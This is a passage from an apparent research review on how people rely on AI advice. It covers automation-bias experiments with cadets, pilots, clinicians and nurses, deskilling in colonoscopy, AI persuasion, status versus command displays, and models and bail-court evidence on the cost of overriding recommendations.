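The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the change was an improvement. Someone who never changed an answer would avoid every wrong suggestion but also reject every right one. The drop to 16% is therefore consistent with better judgement but does not demonstrate it. The top of the scale also includes only 25 participants, those who answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

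A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured errors directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's suggestion, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These rates include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

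The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The same information made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain their results but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and they were much better at the practice rounds, although the adjusted figures allow for that. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a suggestion.

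Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, and conclude that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. This finding is doubtful. They write that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 1,592 trials for the public is close to the 1,560 expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). If they did include them all, many of the "rejections" came from people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

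### When experience helps

People rely more on advice when a task is hard. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined tight time limits with more heavily obscured pictures, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Wang and Du (2018) found in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* that people discounted advice less on difficult tasks, where they were less confident in their first estimates. Bailey and colleagues found that participants who knew nothing about the adviser's quality moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on questions with a definite answer.

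Giving advice more weight on hard questions makes sense if the adviser knows more than the person does. But people are also likely to be least able to check the advice on those questions, because whatever makes a question hard for them also makes it hard to notice that the adviser is wrong. The question may be hard for the adviser too.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two requirements for experts to trust their own judgement over the software's. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with good feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either requirement is met. Kahneman and Klein agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied how firefighters and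 other professionals make good decisions quickly by recognising familiar patterns.

An experienced grid operator may meet both conditions for the daily rise and fall of demand. But few operators have seen enough large cascading failures to learn their patterns, and one who prevents an overload may never find out whether it would have happened. An operator's hunch could therefore deserve very little weight in an emergency, even if it deserves considerable weight on an ordinary afternoon.

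Operators may also have information that the software lacks. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people with private information weigh AI advice naively. Suppose a crew reports that a line is out of service, but the model still treats it as carrying power. The model's forecast for that line deserves no weight, while its forecasts for unaffected lines deserve as much as before. An operator who always moves 40% of the way towards the model's forecast will rely on it too much for the disconnected line and perhaps too little for the others. The paper also cites a finding by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues that warnings and endorsements attached to individual forecasts help people adjust them for unusual cases.

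Experience does not reliably protect people from either kind of mistake. The professional forecasters in Logg's study under-used good advice, while Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. The difference may arise because the forecasters had already made their own estimates, while the pilots were waiting for a system to alert them.

### Vigilance and skill over time

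Most of these experiments last less than two hours, but operators work with the same software for years. A more reliable aid gives them less reason to check it. If it fails once in 1,000 cases, an operator could check it carefully for weeks and find nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better aid may still cause fewer errors in total because it fails less often, but people will catch a smaller share of its failures.

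Skills may also decline if people use them less. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had adopted such a system, looking only at procedures performed without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

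A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians, points out that the study was not randomised and that the patient mix, the season or a longer trend could explain the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, addresses the same question using a Norwegian quality measure, the share of procedures that find a polyp of at least five millimetres.

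AI might also help people to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study is weaker evidence than the Polish one because it was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. Still, beginners get immediate feedback when the software marks a polyp they had overlooked, whereas the main effect on experts may be that they look less carefully.

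### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding the AI improved performance where people were better than the AI, but adding people made performance worse where the AI was better.

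Giving every adviser the same partial weight produces the same pattern, even without any special distrust of machines. In the earlier table, a person who gives every adviser a weight of 0.39 gains slightly from an adviser half as accurate as they are, but remains less accurate than an adviser twice as accurate. Partial weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because many tasks people share with AI require choosing between categories, where a person cannot move partway toward the advice.

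A combination of person and machine can fail to beat the better of the two alone and still be much better than an unaided person, as it was in the second row of the table. In Skitka's experiment, the aid was right about 88% of the time. Students who used it scored about 89%, compared with 84% for those without it, so they benefited from the aid but improved on it very little. For an organisation deciding whether to give an operator software, the relevant comparison is with the unaided operator. Vaccaro's result matters more when someone proposes adding a person to a system that already outperforms people, on the assumption that the person will catch its mistakes.

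### Advice in the form of argument

The advice in these studies was mostly a number, a label or a short instruction. A language model can also argue for its recommendation and answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive such systems are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses for success.

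On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI still moved opinion more after it had coached the debaters. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that the other party had made things up.

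Advising experts differs from persuading the public. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade online volunteers, who gave opinions on political questions and had no instruments to consult and no responsibility for the outcome. A grid operator has training, meters and perhaps a simulator. Knowledge may offer some protection, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But none of the experiments tested specialists on questions within their own field.

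The volume of claims could still be a problem in a control room. An operator with ten minutes to decide can compare an 8% forecast with a threshold and look at the meters, but cannot check 37 claims about why a busbar should be split. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such a slow decline does little to protect an operator, who has to give the order within minutes of reading the argument.

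## Showing a forecast or advising an action: the experiments

An operator with only minutes to act can read very little, so designers of control-room software must choose what to show. A status display shows the estimated state of the world, such as an 8% chance that a line will overload. A command display tells the operator what to do, such as split a busbar. The command would add nothing to the forecast for a perfectly rational operator who knew to split the busbar when the chance of an overload exceeded 5%.

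Researchers have compared the two displays in experiments with people since at least 1990. The older experiments mostly favoured status displays, because wrong commands did more damage than wrong status information. Newer experiments with doctors and nurses complicate that conclusion.

### Pilots, ice and a simulated spacecraft

Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked people to identify aircraft and decide how to respond. Some participants saw the probable identity of each aircraft, some saw a recommendation, some saw both, and some saw neither. When the aid was wrong, performance fell less among those who had seen only the identity than among those who had seen a recommendation.

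Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how 27 pilots handled in-flight icing with and without a decision aid. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and the two call for nearly opposite recoveries. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also told them how to respond. Each flew 20 simulated approaches. Accurate information improved the pilots' handling with either display. With inaccurate information, both groups did worse than the unaided pilots, and the command group did worst. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute the worse performance mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

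Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a command-and-control task. They compared an aid that only organised information with three that supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four aids helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, their users' accuracy fell below that of unaided participants. It fell furthest when the aid named a single best option.

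Manzey and colleagues' own experiment fits less well. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which could fail in nine ways. One group worked without help. A second group had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The third group's aid also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth group's carried them out once the student approved. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

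Six of the 14 students who saw only the diagnosis followed it, as did seven of the 14 who also saw a list of actions and five of the 14 whose aid would carry out the actions. These differences were not significant. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference. Even if three students had followed the aid in one group and nine in another, an exact test would have fallen just short of significance. But any real difference was also likely to be small, because the error was in the diagnosis, which all three aided groups saw. Each diagnosis pointed to a particular repair, so a student who believed it had almost nothing left to decide.

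Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. A rule that operators must open the evidence before approving a recommendation would therefore not have helped most of these students.

### An instruction compared with a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) changed the wording of the advice and kept the model the same. The 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise who took part each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly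 varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants received no AI advice. The others received advice from a language model that the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training it on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to produce a consistent bias. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

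Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for both groups. If participants called the police for half of the white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 61% of comparable African-American men. The table gives the ratios for participants who saw the biased model's advice.

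| Participants and comparison | Advice as an instruction | Advice as a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American vs white | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American vs white | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for the instruction differ significantly from 1, and none of those for the flag do. Participants without AI advice also showed no significant bias, though the summaries stated race and religion so openly that they may have made participants cautious. Clinical expertise did not protect against the biased instruction.

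A result can be significant in one column and not in the other even if the columns don't really differ. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the difference between instruction and flag is real for religion but could be chance for race. The evidence on how closely people followed the model is firmer. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the biased model's instruction was to call as when it was not. For flags from the same model, the ratio was 0.87, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

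The flag protected people from the biased model largely because it had little influence on them. Non-experts did not significantly follow the unbiased model's flags either, and clinicians followed its flags less closely than its instructions (a ratio of 1.57 compared with 2.74). Since the scenarios had no agreed right answers, the experiment cannot show whether people lost anything by ignoring a good model. The flag was also less conspicuous than an instruction, because the descriptive version showed no flag when the model favoured medical help. On the grid, operators who overlooked a status display would not be misled by the model's mistakes, but the display would not help them prevent overloads either.

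### Trauma teams under time pressure

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for emergency department teams, who must quickly decide whether a badly injured child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. This is a case where a recommendation might be most welcome. In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians from six US health systems had limited time to decide on 12 simulated patients. They had no AI support, a display that gathered and summarised the patient's information, or the same display with recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could make some of its recommendations wrong.

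Clinicians made significantly more correct decisions with the information and recommendations than with no support. With the information alone, the improvement over no support was not significant. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment, which had only 35 participants, does not establish whether the recommendations added anything to the information.

The study does show that an imperfect recommendation can be part of a display that helps experts under time pressure, and neither display slowed them down. Many had already formed a view by the time the recommendation appeared at the end of the case, so they could use it as a check. Opinions were sharply divided. Some experts liked having their decision confirmed or questioned, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and might bias them.

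### Poor advice that doctors improved

The most surprising result comes from intensive care. Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied how AI advice affects this choice in difficult cases.

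Their model finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and compares the death rates of those who received each of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It recommends the combination with the lowest rate. Using the records of 6,928 patients not used in training, the researchers estimated that its recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, including patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Doctors need less help with simple cases, where guidelines already exist, so the model's average performance overstated its value to them.

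The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians four to six complex cases each, from a set of six. For every case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments. A panel of five specialists had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating for that patient. Each physician saw one form of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, which came with none. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often choices would have been optimal if physicians had always followed the advice.

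| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid (p = 0.002), but not significantly better than with no advice (p = 0.077) or with options to consider (p = 0.14). No other difference between the observed rates was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that any of the three forms of advice improves on no advice. The researchers had planned a different main analysis, based on the panel's full seven-point ratings. In that analysis, the difference between the single recommendation and options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

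Physicians who saw advice that was usually wrong did much better than the advice, even though it influenced their choices. They chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and this increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. Sivaraman and colleagues also arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment next to the recommended one. The share of these adjacent choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The difference between these changes was highly significant, although the rise on its own was not.

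The researchers call this advice adaptation. In their account, a recommendation that conflicts with the physician's plan leads the physician to look at the patient again and then move partway toward the recommendation. Physicians tended to accept the AI's suggestion about fluids and adjust the vasopressors. Some physicians' comments support this account. One reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

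The figures could also be explained more simply, if the physicians could not tell good advice from bad and every recommendation pulled them about one step towards it on the grid. When the advice was good, nearly half of the unaided choices were already next to it, so one step would take many physicians to the recommended treatment and the share of adjacent choices would fall. When the advice was poor, most unaided choices were further away, so one step would take many physicians to an adjacent treatment and the share would rise. The physicians would then be giving the advice partial weight, as people do in estimation experiments, but when choosing from a grid of treatments instead of estimating a number.

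Under either explanation, the benefit depended on the model's wrong recommendations being close to the optimal treatment on the grid. When the advice was poor, treatments adjacent to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than distant ones, with an odds ratio of 48. A model with larger errors would have drawn physicians towards worse treatments, and six cases are too few to show whether small or large errors are typical.

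The experiment is sometimes relevant to the choice between status and command displays, but it did not test that choice directly, because every forecast participants saw was attached to a treatment. "Options to avoid" are still about actions, and 23 participants complained that they would rather hear what to do than what not to do. The result is better evidence about how to word advice than about whether to give it.

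### Forecasts that mislead

Showing a bare probability can be dangerous even when the AI names no action. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that shows this. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the rest. Participants worked with no AI, with a percentage giving the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both.

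Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are on the researchers' own scale, so they can't be converted into numbers of missed emergencies. They also describe only the extremes, and the average effect would depend on how often the model was badly wrong. Nearly all the participants were students.

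Even so, the pattern is worrying because the algorithm struggled with some patients whom unaided participants had assessed easily. Participants could in principle have corrected the algorithm on those cases, but the misleading percentage led them to treat emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants read the patient's condition, and that participants were not consciously leaving the judgement to the AI.

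A percentage misled nurses badly, while a flag barely influenced the participants in the crisis-hotline experiment. One possible reason is that the hotline summaries were short and complete, so readers could easily judge for themselves whether the man was violent. Intensive-care records contain many readings, and a single number helps organise them. The form of the answer may also matter. A nurse who lowers a rating from 7 to 5 visibly responds to the prediction, but a clinician whose private estimate of the risk of violence rises from 20% to 30% may still send medical help, and the experimenters would record no change.

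### Support for the user's own reasoning

Some researchers think designers should offer something other than a forecast or a command. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a person names the options they are considering and the system provides evidence for and against each without recommending one. Miller argued that recommendations fit poorly with how people make decisions, because they present a conclusion before the person has compared any hypotheses. A grid operator using such a system might ask how splitting a particular busbar would affect the neighbouring lines, then ask the same about paying a generator to reduce its output.

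In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of a software tool with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when a flight could not reach its destination, for example because of a medical emergency or bad weather. Pilots normally plan for this before anything goes wrong, so one version gave unobtrusive hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports, such as poor weather, without recommending any airport. Another stayed in the background until an emergency and then recommended up to three airports. A third combined the two, and a fourth provided the same airport data without AI.

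Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to encourage backward reasoning, in which a pilot starts from the suggested airport and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. They found that continuous hints helped pilots consider factors the software did not cover, and that pilots accepted this support more readily. Decisions were faster when the software combined hints with recommendations. This result counts against removing recommendations altogether, and suggests that a recommendation is easier to use when the person already knows the situation it refers to.

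Other designs direct attention without suggesting a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and co-authors that shows pathologists the parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, but not how the model classified them. The designers set its threshold low so that it would include nearly every suspicious area. A pathologist who finds no tumour in any of them can be fairly confident that the rest of the image has none either. Checking a false alarm takes a few moments, and the pathologist still makes each judgement.

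Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, treat a recommendation as only one of many pieces of information that can help people make a decision. They designed eight such pieces, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done for similar patients, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using them to treat complex sepsis cases. Some helped physicians resolve contradictions in the evidence, for example, while others helped them consider alternatives. The study describes how physicians reasoned, so it cannot show that the information helped them treat patients better.

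The evidence for evaluative support is promising but limited, and its advocates use the term in different ways. The display that summarised information for trauma teams was partly inspired by the idea, and it did not significantly improve decisions by itself. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found more encouraging results in an experiment on nutrition choices. People who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation learned more than people who had no AI, whereas those who received a recommendation after making their own choice did not. This benefit for training may matter to an organisation worried about its operators' skills, but learning more is not the same as making better decisions at the time.

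### Whether explanations help

The usual remedy for blind acceptance is to attach an explanation to the recommendation. An explanation might list the readings that most influenced the model, or state what would have to change for the model to give different advice. Users want these explanations. Requests for the causes behind the AI's advice were one of the two most common themes in the sepsis physicians' comments.

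Experiments have not found that explanations reliably help people spot mistakes. Reviews by Zhang and colleagues and by Mastrianni and colleagues both describe mixed results. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others, even among experts. They can also raise clinicians' confidence in an AI even when the clinicians think the explanation is poor. In the nursing experiment, adding notes about the relevant vital signs to a prediction made no significant difference.

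An explanation can help only if a person reads it and can compare it with something. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance under certain conditions, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people engage with them more when a task is difficult or the reward is high. For an operator who can see that line 14 is working, the explanation "The line is at risk because line 14 is out of service" is much more useful than a list of the model's 20 most heavily weighted inputs.

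Zhang and colleagues think showing the model's confidence is more promising than showing explanations, because in several experiments people relied on advice more appropriately when they could see how confident the model was. But the confidence has to be well calibrated, and models can make wrong predictions with very high confidence. The misleading percentages that the nurses followed were, in effect, errors of this kind.

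### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Sarter and Schroeder looked separately at the cases where the aid was wrong, while the main result for trauma teams covers all cases, including those where the recommendation was right. A command display can do more harm than a status display when the aid is wrong and still produce better decisions on average.

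How reliable the aid would have to be is a short calculation. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right. When it is right, suppose the command display improves the outcome by g compared with the status display, and when it is wrong, suppose it worsens the outcome by h. The command display is better on average if

r × g > (1 − r) × h,

which rearranges to

r > h / (g + h).

Suppose operators given a command choose correctly 5 percentage points more often when the aid is right and 20 points less often when it is wrong. The command display is better only if the aid is right in more than 80% of cases. If the mistakes made with a wrong aid are also more harmful, h must be larger and the aid must be right even more often. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk settings unless the aid is perfectly reliable, which is close to what the formula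 implies when a wrong command could crash an aircraft.

In the formula, g and h are fixed, but they probably change with r, because people check a reliable aid less. This might help explain why half of the students followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid also listed the actions to take, while the sepsis physicians improved on advice that was usually wrong. But each physician saw only three to five pieces of advice, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the model was. They could judge the advice mainly by whether it seemed sensible for the patient.

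Results under time pressure were mixed. Pilots in icing conditions had little time and followed wrong commands, while the sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case and adjusted the advice. Recommendations seem to have helped the trauma clinicians, who were also short of time. Time probably matters most when the aid is wrong. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues, people moved further away from incorrect predictions when they had longer to think.

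Expertise does not generally explain the results either. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots were misled despite their training, and in the hotline experiment biased instructions swayed both clinicians and non-experts. Adam and colleagues acknowledge, however, that choosing between an ambulance and the police is not a strictly medical decision. The sepsis physicians were working within their own specialty, and 78% rated themselves as experts in it. Someone who knows the alternatives well can change part of a recommendation, but a novice who doubts it may have no better option in mind.

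The kind of choice seems to explain more. A hotline worker either calls the police or does not, and a pilot who treats tailplane ice as wing ice does nearly the opposite of what is needed. In such choices, someone who gives wrong advice partial weight either keeps their original answer or switches to the wrong one. A physician can accept the suggested fluids but change the drug dose, so partial weight leads to an intermediate treatment, which may be better than both the advice and the original plan. The trauma decisions were also yes-or-no, but the recommendations were only occasionally wrong. None of these experiments varied the kind of choice while keeping the people and the aid the same, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

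Grid operators make both all-or-nothing choices and choices of degree. A busbar coupler is either open or closed, so an operator must either follow or reject a wrong recommendation to split a busbar, unless the system also offers similar plans. When operators pay generators to change their output, they can choose the size of the change. An operator who doubts advice to cut a power station's output by 200 megawatts can cut it by 100 and watch the effect on the line.

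## When ignoring a recommendation has a price

An operator who doubts a recommendation may follow it anyway to avoid blame. If they ignore advice to re-route power and the line overloads, there will be a record of the warning, and their manager will ask why they did nothing. If they follow the advice and it turns out badly, they can blame the software. A recommendation can therefore change how a decision affects the operator personally, as well as what the operator believes.

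### A model of the price

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who must choose between a safe and a risky action. For a bail judge, jailing the defendant is safe and releasing them is risky. For the grid operator, re-routing is safe and leaving the grid alone is risky. The model has four steps:

1. The software's designer chooses a rule that turns the machine's information into one of two recommendations, "safe" or "risky".
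2. The machine and the person each receive some information that the other lacks. The machine may have learned from thousands of past cases, while the judge hears the defendant answer questions.
3. The person sees the recommendation, estimates the chance of a bad outcome, and acts.
4. The outcome occurs, and the designer and the person bear their losses.

The designer's losses are the two in the threshold rule, C_false for playing safe needlessly and C_miss for taking the risky action when the outcome is bad. The person bears these too, plus an extra loss, Δ, if they take the risky action against a "safe" recommendation and the outcome is bad. After a "safe" recommendation, they therefore play safe when

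p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss + Δ).

The model also allows an extra loss when someone rejects a recommendation to take the risky option and plays safe needlessly, but this loss is often smaller. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, and nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

With C_false at 1 and C_miss at 19, the company's threshold is 5%. Suppose the operator counts the blame for ignoring a correct warning as a further loss of 30. Their own threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. The system recommends re-routing, but a crew has just reported that wind is cooling the line more than forecast. Taking both into account, the operator puts the chance of an overload at 3%.

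| | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Re-route | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Leave alone | 0.57 | 1.47 |

The company would prefer the operator to leave the grid alone, but the operator re-routes, and the crew's report is wasted.

The effect is starker when the two mistakes are equally bad and the threshold starts at 50%. If Δ is three times the loss from either mistake, the threshold falls to 20%. Someone who puts the chance of a bad outcome at 30% will then follow a "safe" recommendation even though they think it is more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

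The extra loss may come from an institution, for example when a malpractice case depends on whether a doctor departed from accepted practice. It may also be psychological. According to prospect theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point and care more about losses than about equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, Δ equals C_miss. The operator's threshold then falls from 5% to about 2.6%, even if nobody reviews the decision.

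In the model, a larger Δ never helps the designer, because it makes people act less on what they know. It does the most harm in uncertain cases, since a person who is sure of the outcome isn't worried about making a mistake. A recommendation can even be worse than none, which could not happen if Δ were zero and the person interpreted the advice correctly.

### Designing advice around the price

McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving the recommendation that carries a penalty if ignored less often, and withholding advice when the algorithm is least certain. One of their examples shows how much each change might achieve. The machine and the person each have a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the outcome is bad if the sum is at least 1. In the table, each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and Δ is 3.

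| Advice | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| "Safe" or "risky", with no extra loss | 12.5% |
| "Safe" or "risky", with the extra loss | 14.8% |
| The same, with "safe" given less often | 14.4% |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know", with the extra loss | 9.1% |

Recommending "safe" in 42% of cases instead of 50% undoes very little of the damage here. Adding a "don't know" option helps much more, but mainly because it tells the person that the risk is intermediate. The option would reduce errors from 12.5% to 8.3% even if ignoring a recommendation carried no extra loss.

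If the person already sees the machine's full risk estimate, a recommendation adds no information in this model and can only distort the decision. But leaving it out may not be enough, because an operator who knows that the threshold is 5% may read a forecast of 8% as advice to re-route. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding estimates close to the threshold can then help, because those estimates are the least informative about what to do. A control room that tried this would have to make sure that operators did not mistake a missing estimate for a fault.

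These results assume that people combine the advice with their own information correctly, which the experiments on advice-taking give reason to doubt.

### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested whether the most accurate advice is also the most useful. Their 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictitious applicants, and earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The best possible decisions based on either the role or the personality type alone would be correct 76% of the time.

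The "predictive" algorithm gave the recommendation most likely to be right for each personality type. The "complementary" algorithm left the engineers out, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway, and gave the best recommendation for everyone else. The two differed only on type E, which the predictive algorithm recommended hiring and the complementary one did not. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

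| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Departures from advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, silent on B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, silent on B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Participants overruled the complementary algorithm more often than the predictive one, and did better with it. The complementary algorithm could not have outperformed the predictive one if participants had followed every recommendation, and it helped because they overruled its recommendations for the engineers.

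Withholding advice improved results with the predictive algorithm but made no statistically detectable difference with the complementary one. A perfectly rational person using the complementary version that withheld advice would have made only one mistake in 25, while participants made far more. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that this version was too complicated.

Nobody blamed these participants for overriding the advice, so the experiment did not test the effect of the extra loss. A company that penalised overrides might get worse results from the complementary algorithm, because its managers would be afraid to hire the type E engineers.

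### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Evidence on the consequences of ignoring a recommendation comes from courts. After an arrest, a judge may require the defendant to deposit money before leaving jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 such decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges usually made them in a few minutes, after a phone call with a court officer. The officer could tell them whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high.

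In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk". The judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if it mattered only for the information it carried. It should have made judges more lenient if it protected them from blame.

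Judges became more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because of the label and partly because fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, and she attributes the 6.2-point increase to the recommendation.

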